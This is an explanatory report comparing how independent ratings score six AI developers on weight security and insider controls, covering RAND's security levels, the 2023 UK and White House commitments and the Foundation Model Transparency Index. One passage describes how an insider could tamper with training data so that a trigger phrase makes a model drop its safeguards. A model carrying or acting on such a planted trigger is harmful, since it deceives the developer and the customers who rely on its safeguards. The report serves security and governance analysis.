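# Independent ratings of Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, DeepSeek and Zhipu on security and insider controls

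## What the ratings try to measure and what companies disclose

University researchers, non-profit groups and one individual analyst, all outside the AI industry, rate AI developers with scores or letter grades for how carefully they test their models, protect them and govern themselves. Each rating is divided into criteria, the individual items to be scored, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. The raters take most of their evidence from what the companies have published.

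Raters can see very little of how six AI developers guard their models against their own employees: Meta, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), Microsoft, Amazon, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu, which recent reports often list as Z.ai. A company that publishes nothing on the subject may have strict controls that it would rather not describe to attackers, or it may have no controls. The rater still has to score the company or leave it out.

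### Why a developer's own staff are a security risk

The valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained that stealing them avoids the expense of training. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI a reported $78 million, and Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. RAND estimated at the time that running a copy cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, though the weights might reveal it. Once the thief has both, nobody monitors the copy's use or has any way to recall it. RAND counted one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked permanently, and cited press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

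Unlike an outsider, who has to break in to reach the weights, an employee may already have access because the job requires it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

The obvious danger is that an employee steals a copy of the weights and sells it, posts it online or takes it to a foreign government. Companies can guard against this by limiting who has access to the weights. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, reserves the weights of high-risk models for core research, safety and security teams. RAND pointed to a more precise way to limit access. Most work needs only the model's answers, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that lets staff query the model but not copy it.

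Secret changes to a model are harder to notice than theft because no files leave the company. An engineer who can write to the training data or the weights could teach a model to drop its safeguards whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the company would then unknowingly release the altered model to customers. Two-person approval guards against this by blocking any change one employee proposes to the live model until a second employee approves it. Amazon states in its framework that it applies two-person rules to "more sensitive operations", but does not list them.

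An employee can misuse a model without stealing it or tampering with it. Developers often have internal versions of a model that lack the safeguards customers encounter. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* provides for tuning a model until it refuses nothing, so that testers can find out how much harm it could do. An employee with access to such a version could get help breaking into a network that no customer would get. A usage log records who asked which model for what, and the employee cannot edit it. The log doesn't prevent misuse, but it gives the company a way to detect it.

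Insider controls limit and record what a developer's staff and contractors do with its models. According to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release in April 2026, using access that the company had given to an outside contractor.

Meta concedes that strict limits on who can access a model's weights are incompatible with active development, which requires a broader team. This is one reason Meta and Microsoft both tighten access as a model becomes more dangerous, instead of starting with the strictest limits.

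### RAND's security levels

Many raters borrowed RAND's standard for good security. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights. RAND's team sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, asked experts which attacks each class could carry out, and defined five security levels, each with its own list of measures.

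The speaker in *Security* summarizes level 1 as holding off amateurs, level 3 as holding off cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as meant for a developer that a nation-state has made its priority target. Level 2 covers professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 4 covers the routine operations of capable state agencies.

Level 3 is the first to cover insiders, and it adds cybercrime gangs at the same time. If a rater asks only whether a developer has reached level 3, a company with strong defences against hackers but careless control of staff access would fail, and the score would not show which threat it had failed to guard against.

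The scale also rests on expert judgement, not measurement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 from frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. Its estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks are rough averages of these experts' opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. That seems reasonable for a first attempt.

Developers do not publish their level either. The speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives another outside estimate, placing frontier companies at roughly level 3. RAND's advice on first steps may be easier to check than the levels. In a newsletter about the report, RAND urged developers to cut the number of people with access to weights, set up insider threat programmes and bring in outside teams to stage attacks.

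RAND's security levels do not cover models whose weights the developer has released to the public, since guarding a file that anybody can download is pointless. This exclusion matters for DeepSeek and Zhipu, which release the weights of many of their models, and for Meta, which has also released model weights. An open release ends the theft problem for that model, but an unreleased successor could still be stolen, and an employee could still tamper with a model before its release.

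The other gap is know-how, meaning the research techniques behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to these techniques, lists 44 ways of stealing them and proposes five further levels. An employee can pass on some of them in a brief conversation, which securing the weights does not prevent. RAND calls the new scale descriptive, not prescriptive. It published the scale on 20 July 2026, too late to be part of the evidence behind any of the ratings that cover the six companies.

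### Practice, promise and disclosure

Suppose a rater wants to know whether a developer requires two people to approve any copying of model weights. The practice is what happens when an engineer tries to copy them alone. A promise is the company's commitment to have such a rule, either now or once its models reach some level of danger. A disclosure is what the company has told the public about its current rule.

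A company's security practices can differ from what it discloses and what it promises. A rater who works from public documents gives no credit to a company that enforces a security rule without disclosing it, but full credit to one that announces the rule and lets engineers skip it. A company that promises the rule for a future model could get anything from zero to full credit, depending on how the rater has worded the criterion.

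California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. A rater who relies on published documents can check whether a company has done the first two, but not whether it complies. The relevant passage of the bill is reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

The companies' own documents mix disclosure, promises and practice. xAI (2026) reports that it encrypts its weights and restricts access by role, which is disclosure. It also promises to maintain a documented "Security Goal" that names the attackers it defends against, including insiders, but does not commit to publishing it. Finally, it cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accountant checks whether controls worked over a period of time. These come closer to showing practice than anything else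 in the framework, although xAI does not say whether the auditors looked at staff access to weights.

Microsoft promises tighter measures for models that score high in one of its risk categories, but readers of its framework cannot tell which Microsoft models, if any, have scored that high. Amazon describes its staff controls as practices already in place.

Some raters try to assess practice directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, produced its *AI Safety Index* (2026) with a panel of seven experts. One of the index's six domains covers only risk assessments that companies have carried out and ignores stated commitments. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire to fill gaps in the public record, but the answers are self-reported. Otherwise, outsiders learn about practice mainly when something goes wrong, as with the contractor's access at Anthropic.

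### What the six companies have published

Most ratings start from a company's safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies and manages severe risks from its most capable models. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, including ones from Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon but none from DeepSeek or Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, reported that the two Chinese companies still had not published one.

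| Company | Main public document | Latest known version | Does it mention insiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Version 2, 7 April 2026 | Yes: theft of or tampering with weights by "internal and external threat actors" |
| xAI | *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, formerly the *Risk Management Framework* | In effect from 30 June 2026 | Yes: "insider threats" are among the attackers that its security goal must cover |
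| Microsoft | *Frontier Governance Framework* | February 2026 | Yes: security for high-risk models must withstand most insider threats |
| Amazon | *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | February 2025 | Yes, in the most detail: background checks, monitoring of staff access, two-person rules |
| DeepSeek | No framework as of June 2026 | None | No framework in which to look |
| Zhipu | No framework as of June 2026 | None | No framework in which to look |

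All four frameworks mention insiders, so a criterion that required only a mention would not distinguish between them. METR's survey has the same limitation: METR found security for model weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks, but that count treats a single sentence the same as a long appendix.

Amazon describes its security controls in a long appendix to its framework. It runs background checks on new staff where local law permits and monitors their access to code and design documents for unusual patterns, which a security team follows up. Engineers and data scientists must belong to the right permission group and log in with a hardware token before they can access any model data. But most of these controls apply to the whole company, and although some operations require two people, the appendix does not specify whether copying a model's weights is one of them. The framework is also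 the oldest of the four. Amazon committed to reviewing it at least once a year, but no later version had been found by October 2026.

Microsoft's disclosures are the next most detailed. For high-risk models, it promises encrypted weights, restricted access and simulated attacks by security testers. It mentions enhanced logging on tamper-resistant workstations only as a measure that critical-risk models "will likely" need. It also names RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights but does not commit to a particular level.

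Meta is much briefer. It maintains "a baseline of controls" over weights, which it does not describe, and starts protocols to tighten access when a model reaches its high or critical threshold. At the critical threshold, Meta commits to preventing theft and tampering only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, a qualification it does not make at the high threshold. Meta promises that the report accompanying each major model will include an overview of how it protects the weights against internal threats.

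*Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample document on METR's website that follows the European Union's code of practice, calls for encryption of unreleased weights, limits on unmonitored internal access to them, and mitigations against insider threats. Amazon's published documents cover most of these measures, while Meta's only mention the insider threat and access controls.

A rating depends on which version of a company's framework the rater read. The change log for Meta's April revision records that the measure for critical-risk models went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", although *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the new, longer framework as more rigorous. Scores given before April therefore apply to a different commitment. xAI changed its framework faster. Its *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August 2025, a version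 under the new title (xAI, 2025) was out by 31 December, and the current text took effect on 30 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence four weeks before that, so its summer grade for xAI cannot reflect the current text.

DeepSeek and Zhipu have signed a common set of safety commitments with other Chinese developers. A rater can count each signature as a promise, but the shared text does not describe who at either company can access the model weights.

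### Which ratings cover which company

Five ratings matter for these companies. One team of researchers scored how far signatories had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what developers disclose. AI Lab Watch is the work of a single analyst. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores safety frameworks. The fifth is the Future of Life Institute's index.

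| Rating | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon | DeepSeek | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025) | Yes | Yes | No (rated in 2024) | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Lab Watch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SaferAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute (summer 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

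A "no" here means the company was not rated, which differs from a score of zero. Often the rating's design excludes the company. A company that made no White House commitments can't be rated on keeping them, and SaferAI can't score a company that has no framework. DeepSeek and Zhipu avoided a low SaferAI score because they had published less than the companies that received one.

Only Meta appears in all five ratings in the table. None of them covers Zhipu together with Microsoft or Amazon, so any ranking of the six companies would have to combine scores from different scales. The Future of Life Institute's index leaves out Amazon, the company with the most explicit public account of its insider controls.

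## Scores for promises made to governments

In 2023 the British government asked AI companies to publish their policies for keeping their most capable models safe, and the White House asked companies to promise safety measures for such models. Outside researchers later scored the companies' responses to each government. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had responded to both, so they received two sets of scores, while xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu received none.

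### Policies written for the 2023 UK summit

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked several AI companies to describe their policies in nine areas, including security. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023) links to the replies of seven companies. The government published that page on 27 October, along with its own list of good practices in those areas, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Its announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, made clear that companies did not have to adopt these practices, so a company that ignored one had not broken a promise.

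In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies of six companies with the 42 practices on the government's list. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence hosts the review on its website. Fifteen researchers did the scoring, including specialists in AI regulation, forecasting and language model security.

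Reviewers gave a company two points if its policy met a practice, one if it might meet it and none if it did not. At least two people checked each score. The reviewers then converted each company's total, out of a possible 84 points, into a percentage and a letter grade. An A required 90%, and anything below 50% was an F.

Reviewers could give one point to a vague paragraph. They had no separate score for a practice that a policy never mentioned, so they marked it "fails to meet best practice", even though a reader of the policy couldn't know whether the company followed the practice.

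Anthropic came first with 82%. Microsoft tied with Google DeepMind at 75%, a C, and OpenAI scored 74%. Amazon scored 58%, an E, and Meta came last with 48%, an F. In points, Microsoft scored about 63, Amazon about 49 and Meta about 40.

Security accounted for 16 of the 84 points, with two points for each of the eight security practices the government listed. Only the eighth practice, "appropriate personnel security controls to mitigate insider risk", is devoted to employees. The seventh also covers personnel security, but together with physical security and cybersecurity. The two practices were worth four points in total, so a company that did nothing about personnel security could still get an A.

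The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent. Their one reservation was that Microsoft could show more commitment to protecting model weights, for example through multi-party authorisation, which works like two-person approval. The reviewers mentioned no other insider control in their comments on any company. Microsoft lost most of its points in other areas. On managing risks as models become more capable, it had only referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing.

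### What Amazon left out

Amazon's policy was short and less detailed than the others. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called its section on physical security at the company's data centres particularly strong. But physical security does little to stop an engineer who can log in to the machines remotely.

The reviewers marked Amazon down on reporting and information sharing. Amazon's policy did not mention risk management or model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose and limitations. It also did not discuss sharing more information with governments or commit the company to third-party audits.

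At least one of these omissions is weak evidence of what Amazon was doing. Amazon wrote on its responsible AI web page that it had announced "AI Service Cards" at a conference in 2022, to tell customers about the intended uses and limitations of its AI services. These cards are similar to model cards, but Amazon did not mention them in the document that the reviewers were scoring.

Anthropic lost points in a similar way. It seemed to have read the government's questions about training data as questions about user data only, so it did not describe how it collected or audited its other training data. A reviewer who scores one document per company will mark companies down for misunderstandings like this as well as for real gaps.

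The government's list also gave companies a reason to publish less about security. It advised that some sensitive information, such as the cybersecurity measures used while developing a model, might need to go directly to security agencies. A company could have followed this advice by briefing the agencies in full and publishing very little, but its score would have been lower as a result.

### Meta's open models

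Meta lost most of its points on security controls and on preventing misuse. The reviewers linked this to the company releasing its model weights to the public, and quoted the government's view that developers of open models have less oversight of how people use them.

The low score therefore partly reflects a business decision that Meta had announced openly. It is weaker evidence about Meta's staff. A company could publish its finished models and still keep careful records of who handled them before release, but the overall score would not distinguish it from one that kept none.

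Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review, asked for criticism and published the spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores. The review is most useful as a record of which companies took the government's request seriously in October 2023.

### The White House commitments

The White House obtained firmer promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody revoked the commitments.

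The third commitment covers the weights of unreleased models and, unlike the British list, makes insider controls a promise. Signatories promised to store and work with the weights in a secure environment, to limit access to people whose jobs require it and to set up "a robust insider threat detection program". The program was supposed to match the protection each company gives its most valuable trade secrets.

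In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and two colleagues from Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the commitments, and gave each company one point or none per indicator.

For each indicator they wrote down what would count. The three on model weights have strict wording:

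- **Security practices for weights:** the company must have controls that protect the weights in particular. General good practice in cloud security or cybersecurity earns nothing.
- **Insider threat detection:** the company must run such a programme in relation to its models or AI services.
- **Limited access:** only authorised staff who need the weights for their work may reach them. Restricting access to data or code is not enough.

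The last two are insider controls, and together they make up two of the 30 points.

The scores are based only on information that each company had deliberately published about itself by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis were excluded. The paper treats this as fairer because "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". The researchers first collected each company's main documents, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed on each indicator, and read what it found.

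Two authors scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, which is a bit generous for yes-or-no questions, where two people tossing coins would agree half the time. All four authors discussed the remaining quarter of the scores until they settled on an answer. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

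### Overall scores and security scores

OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%, with an average of 53.3%. Microsoft scored 73.3% (22 of 30 points), and Amazon and Meta tied at 66.7% (20 points).

These overall scores are a weak measure of security because only a tenth of the points come from the three indicators on protecting model weights. Four points come from watermarking and related ways of tracing AI-generated content, and companies whose models produce no sound or images got those points automatically. Amazon received its point for watermarking audio because its Nova models had no audio features. Meta could therefore match Amazon's overall score with no points for protecting weights.

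| Company | Overall | Security practices for weights | Insider threat detection | Limited access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero, but elsewhere the paper gives 22.9%, with ten zeros. The figures differ because they treat Palantir differently. Palantir is a software company that, to the authors' knowledge, did not develop frontier models. It gets full marks in the higher average because the commitment did not apply to it, and a zero in the lower one. Scores for the companies that do develop such models are the same in both versions. None of them got all three points, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic did best with two each.

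Scores for insider threat detection were even lower. Fourteen of the 16 companies scored zero, and Palantir received its point automatically. Only Anthropic earned the point, because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. OpenAI, which ranked first overall, scored zero.

### Why the three companies lost their points

The authors published a short reason for every score, which makes it possible to see what they actually found.

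Meta had stated that it intended to detect insider threats, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it provided no evidence that it had done so. This is the study's clearest case of a promise without a disclosure. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence about detecting insider threats to explain Meta's zero on limited access. This may be a copying error, and the sentence doesn't show what Meta had published about access.

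Meta's zero on security practices is also hard to interpret. Each company was scored on its flagship model at the end of 2024, which for Meta was Llama 3.3. The commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it stopped applying to Llama 3.3 on the day Meta released the model's weights. Meta still got a zero, although Palantir got full marks because the commitment did not apply to Palantir. The zero is defensible, since Meta had to protect Llama 3.3 until its release and presumably had other models in development. But it shows only that Meta had not described such protection.

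Microsoft got its point for limited access because it controlled who could reach its AI technology and logged access requests to spot anomalies and unauthorised attempts. It got a zero for insider threat detection because it had not described a programme connected with its Phi models or its AI services. Checking logs for odd behaviour by people with accounts is a large part of detecting insider threats, but this control was counted only under limited access, so anyone who looked only at the insider threat score would miss it.

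Amazon earned its point for security practices by describing how its cloud business, AWS, protects model weights. For insider threats, the raters noted "No evidence specific to Nova found", which leaves open whether Amazon had described a company-wide programme. They also found no evidence that Amazon limited access to weights to the staff who needed them.

The criteria do not seem to have been applied equally strictly to every company. Cohere said that employees could use cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools only if their role required it. It got a zero because cloud infrastructure is not the same as model weights. Microsoft got a point based on access to "AI technology", which is not obviously more specific. Weight security has three yes-or-no indicators, so each such decision moves a company's score by 33 percentage points, and the gap between Microsoft and Amazon amounts to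 one decision.

### What the authors mean by a zero

Wang and colleagues write that a zero means "our search process did not surface such documentation". Either the documents they found did not contain enough evidence that the company had kept its commitment, or "no relevant documents were found through our search process".

So a company can score zero because its document was too vague, because it published nothing or because the search missed something. The authors admit that they may have missed documents, since companies take down old ones and bury important ones deep in their websites. They also accept that a company may have kept its promise without publishing any proof. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and it covers what a model can do and how the company tested it. A signatory could have set up an insider threat programme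 in 2023, never mentioned it and still fully complied with the commitment on weights.

Nvidia and Salesforce also scored zero, although both sell customers services that detect insider threats. According to the scoring notes, neither company had made clear that it used such services to protect its own models. A company that sells these tools probably uses them itself, but it scores zero unless it makes that clear.

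The paper defends its method because the companies had made their promises in public and had advocated transparency. It concedes that full openness about security could itself weaken security. But each of the three indicators on weights had been met by at least one company, and the paper infers that the others could disclose more without harm. This seems sound for a bare statement that an insider threat programme exists, which would have earned the point and given an attacker very little useful information.

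That standard is weak because a bare statement proves little. Anthropic got its point on insider threats for a policy indicating that it had a programme, and the study did not assess how well the programme worked. A score of one is better evidence than a zero, but it still rests on the company's own account.

Outsiders can test some promises directly. In *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting going?*, Jones (2024) examined how companies handle reports of security flaws and flaws in their models, and sent in test reports to see whether the process worked. As of February 2024, he gave Microsoft 18 points out of 20, Meta 14 and Amazon 6. Wang and colleagues later scored a related commitment from documents, and gave Microsoft two points out of two and Meta and Amazon one each. These results do not contradict each other, because the two exercises used different criteria and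 were months apart, but Jones found a wide gap between Meta and Amazon where the document review scored them equally. Nobody outside a company can run such a test on its insider controls, because that would mean trying to copy the weights from an employee's account.

Another way to assess companies is to ask them directly. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review* for which the journalist Melissa Heikkilä contacted the first seven signatories. Six replied, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, though Wang and colleagues describe the replies as brief. Asking can produce information that companies haven't published, but their own accounts don't prove that they kept their promises.

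The paper favors fixing the problem in the commitments themselves. It recommends that governments state what evidence would show that a company has kept a promise, and ask for a public report, for example six months after the promise is made. If the White House had done this in 2023, failing to report would itself have broken a commitment, and raters would not have had to guess whether a company that published nothing had kept its promises.

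### How far the scores still apply

Both sets of scores are dated. The British review describes policies from October 2023, and its web page showed no update as of November 2025. Wang and colleagues call their study a one-off analysis, in contrast to indices that score the same companies repeatedly. They published it in August 2025 with a cut-off date of 31 December 2024, and a shorter conference version followed with the same cut-off.

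The two results are also less independent than they look. For all three of Meta's zeros on weights and both of Microsoft's points, Wang and colleagues cite the policy that the company prepared for the 2023 UK summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had already scored those same policies. Both exercises rank Microsoft above Meta on security, but this agreement is largely about how to read the same two documents, which were more than a year old by the end of 2024.

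Amazon's scores are the most out of date. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* came out in February 2025, about six weeks after the cut-off for the White House study. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, describes how Amazon tests for them and lists the corresponding safeguards. The British reviewers had found this kind of risk management missing in 2023.

The staff controls in its appendix might have earned Amazon the point for limited access. The point for insider threat detection is less certain, because most of those controls apply to the whole company and the scorers wanted evidence about Nova. Either way, Amazon's zero on insider threats does not describe what the company discloses now.

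Neither exercise covered the next round of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Wang and colleagues list Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Zhipu among the signatories. DeepSeek did not sign. According to METR, the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks.

Of those five signatories, only Zhipu had still not published one by June 2026. Without knowing what happens inside the company, a rater can tell that Zhipu has not kept its promise to publish the document, but cannot tell from this who at Zhipu can copy the weights.

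## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers based mainly at Stanford, scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that support many different products. A company gets a point for each of 100 questions it answers well enough in public, and no points for practices it doesn't disclose. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, two of the index's authors, also worked on the White House study.

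The 2025 index is the third edition. For the first, in 2023, the researchers gathered all the evidence themselves. The chart in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows Meta first among ten companies and Amazon last, with 12 points. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because the companies disclosed new information in them. For 2025 the researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made several others stricter. The average fell to 41, partly because the questions were harder, but some companies had also become less open. Meta, for example, published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

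### How companies earn points

Each question, or indicator, has a one-sentence definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. The index has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 on the model itself and 36 on what happens once people use it. Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit.

In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship models covering all 100 indicators. Companies had four weeks, or up to six on request. Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, says on its page *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) that seven companies submitted reports, including Amazon and Meta. The centre publishes the reports, so a company can earn points by disclosing something for the first time in its report.

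The researchers wrote the reports for six other companies themselves, including xAI and DeepSeek. They searched company websites, code repositories, technical papers and regulatory filings, and a Chinese-speaking author covered the non-English material. They also had an AI agent search the companies' own pages, and checked its findings by hand. For xAI, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on four. For DeepSeek, those figures were 11 and nine. Since each missed so much that the other found, there are probably some disclosures that neither found.

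Two researchers then scored each company independently on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

Every company received its draft scores, even if it had not written a report, and had a week to send a first response. Many then argued their case in emails and online meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators and gained nearly ten points, a large gain given the final average of 41. Wan and colleagues name DeepSeek, but not xAI, among the companies that responded at this stage without having written a report. A company that ignores its draft scores risks losing points for information it has already published.

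### Totals for the six companies

| Company | Model scored | Who wrote the report | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Amazon | 39 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | The researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Meta | 31 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | The researchers | 14 |
| Microsoft | None | Declined to take part | Not rated |
| Zhipu | None | Did not reply | Not rated |

The paper gives Meta's total as 28 in one passage, but 31 fits its other figures.

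Microsoft and Zhipu were not scored because they did not take part. xAI and DeepSeek did not submit reports either, but the researchers scored them anyway because they considered both companies too important to leave out. xAI tied for last place with Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Of the companies that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said it was too busy.

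Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. One reason is that a company can disclose facts that no outside search would find. But these companies also seem more open in general. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something to the public, such as its terms of use or model weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

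DeepSeek finished one point ahead of Meta. It earned four of the nine points for information about computing power, while Meta earned two. Amazon scored zero for basic information about its model but got full marks for describing safeguards for the customers and developers who use it. These differences have little to do with how well each company protects its model weights.

### A worked example from xAI

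Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* sets out the evidence and reasoning behind xAI's scores. Indicator 24 covers whether a company discloses the amount and type of hardware used in the final training run. The researchers found two relevant pages on xAI's website. In a press release, xAI wrote that it had trained Grok 3 on its Colossus cluster with ten times the computing power of earlier leading models. The page about Colossus said the cluster had 200,000 GPUs, the processors that perform most of the computation in training, as of 27 May 2025.

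Under the notes for this indicator, a company gets no point if it discloses the hardware it generally uses but not the hardware it used for the model in question. The researchers gave xAI a zero because they could not tell whether it had used all of Colossus to train Grok 3. xAI could have earned the point with one sentence like the sample answer: "Our model was trained using 1000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs."

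Indicator 25 covers who provided the computing power. The researchers concluded from the same two pages that xAI owned the cluster, so they awarded the point.

The first score, a zero, means only that xAI had not told the public how much hardware it used to train Grok 3.

Other zeros in xAI's report have different causes. The researchers found nothing on where xAI licenses data and wrote "Not disclosed". They quoted a long passage from xAI's privacy policy on its use of customer data in training, but decided that it did not directly address the question. As in the White House study, both cases score zero.

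On some indicators, a company can earn the point by explaining why it can't answer. If it can't measure the energy used in training because another company holds the data, it gets the point for stating what information it lacks and why. If its contracts forbid it to reveal what it pays for licensed data, it gets the point for disclosing that restriction.

### Indicators on security and staff

Only one of the 100 indicators, "Model theft prevention measures", is about protecting model weights. It measures whether a company discloses "the security measures used to prevent unauthorized copying" or unauthorized public release of the weights. It first appeared in the 2025 edition, so it has no earlier scores. Amazon earned the point, while Meta, DeepSeek and xAI did not.

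These scores follow from Wan and colleagues' results for five indicators on mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce a model's risks. Amazon earned three of the five points. It got one for listing its mitigations and another for matching them to particular risks. It got none for showing how well they worked, and no company disclosed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of them. Amazon's third point must therefore be for the remaining indicator, which covers theft. DeepSeek earned one of the five points, for listing its mitigations, and Meta and xAI earned none.

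Four other indicators deal with security flaws and incidents:

- **AI bug bounty:** does the company run a public programme that rewards people for finding flaws in the model?
- **Responsible disclosure policy:** has it clearly defined how outsiders can report flaws?
- **Safe harbor:** does it disclose its policy on legal action against researchers who test the model in good faith?
- **Security incident reporting protocol:** "Are major security incidents involving the model disclosed?"

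The four security indicators belong to a group of seven on monitoring a model after release. The other three cover misuse incidents, cooperation with governments and user feedback. Amazon earned four of the seven points and Meta two. DeepSeek and xAI earned none, so both scored zero on all four security indicators.

A few more indicators sound as if they might cover staff access, but they ask about other things:

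| Indicator | What it asks for | Amazon | DeepSeek | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization chart | How the company organises the employees who develop and deploy the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal compute allocation | How it divides computing power among its teams | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialized access | Whether it gives some outside groups special access to the model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

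The indicators on "internal products and services" cover products that the company itself sells or runs, not employees' use of the model. An indicator on whistleblower protection covers employees' ability to report problems, but not their access to models.

The index's closest indicator to internal use covers the stages of a model's release. Google said in its answer that it may test a model internally before giving it to trusted outsiders, but did not say which employees use the model early or under what limits.

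None of the 100 indicators specifically covers which employees can copy the weights, whether the company logs employees' use of its models, or whether a second person must approve sensitive changes. A company could describe these controls under the theft indicator, since they help prevent copying. But Amazon's point on that indicator does not show that it described them, and a company could in principle score 100 without mentioning insider controls.

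### What a zero on model theft means

The zeros for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI are good evidence that these companies had not publicly described their protections well enough. Meta could have described them in its own report. The researchers searched for evidence on DeepSeek and xAI, and sent all three companies their draft scores before publication. The indicator measures disclosure, so it is fair to give a company a zero for not disclosing its protections.

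The same zeros are not evidence of weak security. Those for Meta and DeepSeek are even harder to interpret, because the researchers scored models with open weights, which nobody needs to steal. An open release does not rule out the theft point, though, since the mitigation scores imply that IBM and AI21 Labs earned it for models whose weights they had also released.

Like the White House study, Wan and colleagues argue that companies could disclose enough to earn the point with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google earned it even though both cite security as a reason to withhold other information. In all, eight of the 13 companies earned the point, which makes it hard for Meta or xAI to claim that they can't safely disclose anything.

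The researchers contrast this result with the White House study's low scores for protecting model weights, and they credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures. The comparison is loose because the two studies covered different companies and used different indicators. Companies may have published more without improving their security.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, reports that ten companies disclosed none of the key information about their models' environmental impact, but makes no claim about how large that impact was. It is easy to lose this distinction between disclosure and actual impact when summarising the index.

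The Foundation Model Transparency Index reports that just four of 13 companies "evaluate risks prior to release and report results upon release". Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI are among the other nine. Any of them could have tested its model thoroughly and kept the results private. The researchers did not check whether the nine companies test for risks, or whether xAI has any protection against theft.

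The index's total scores would make a poor security ranking. Amazon finished 25 points ahead of xAI, but only one of those points comes from the theft indicator.

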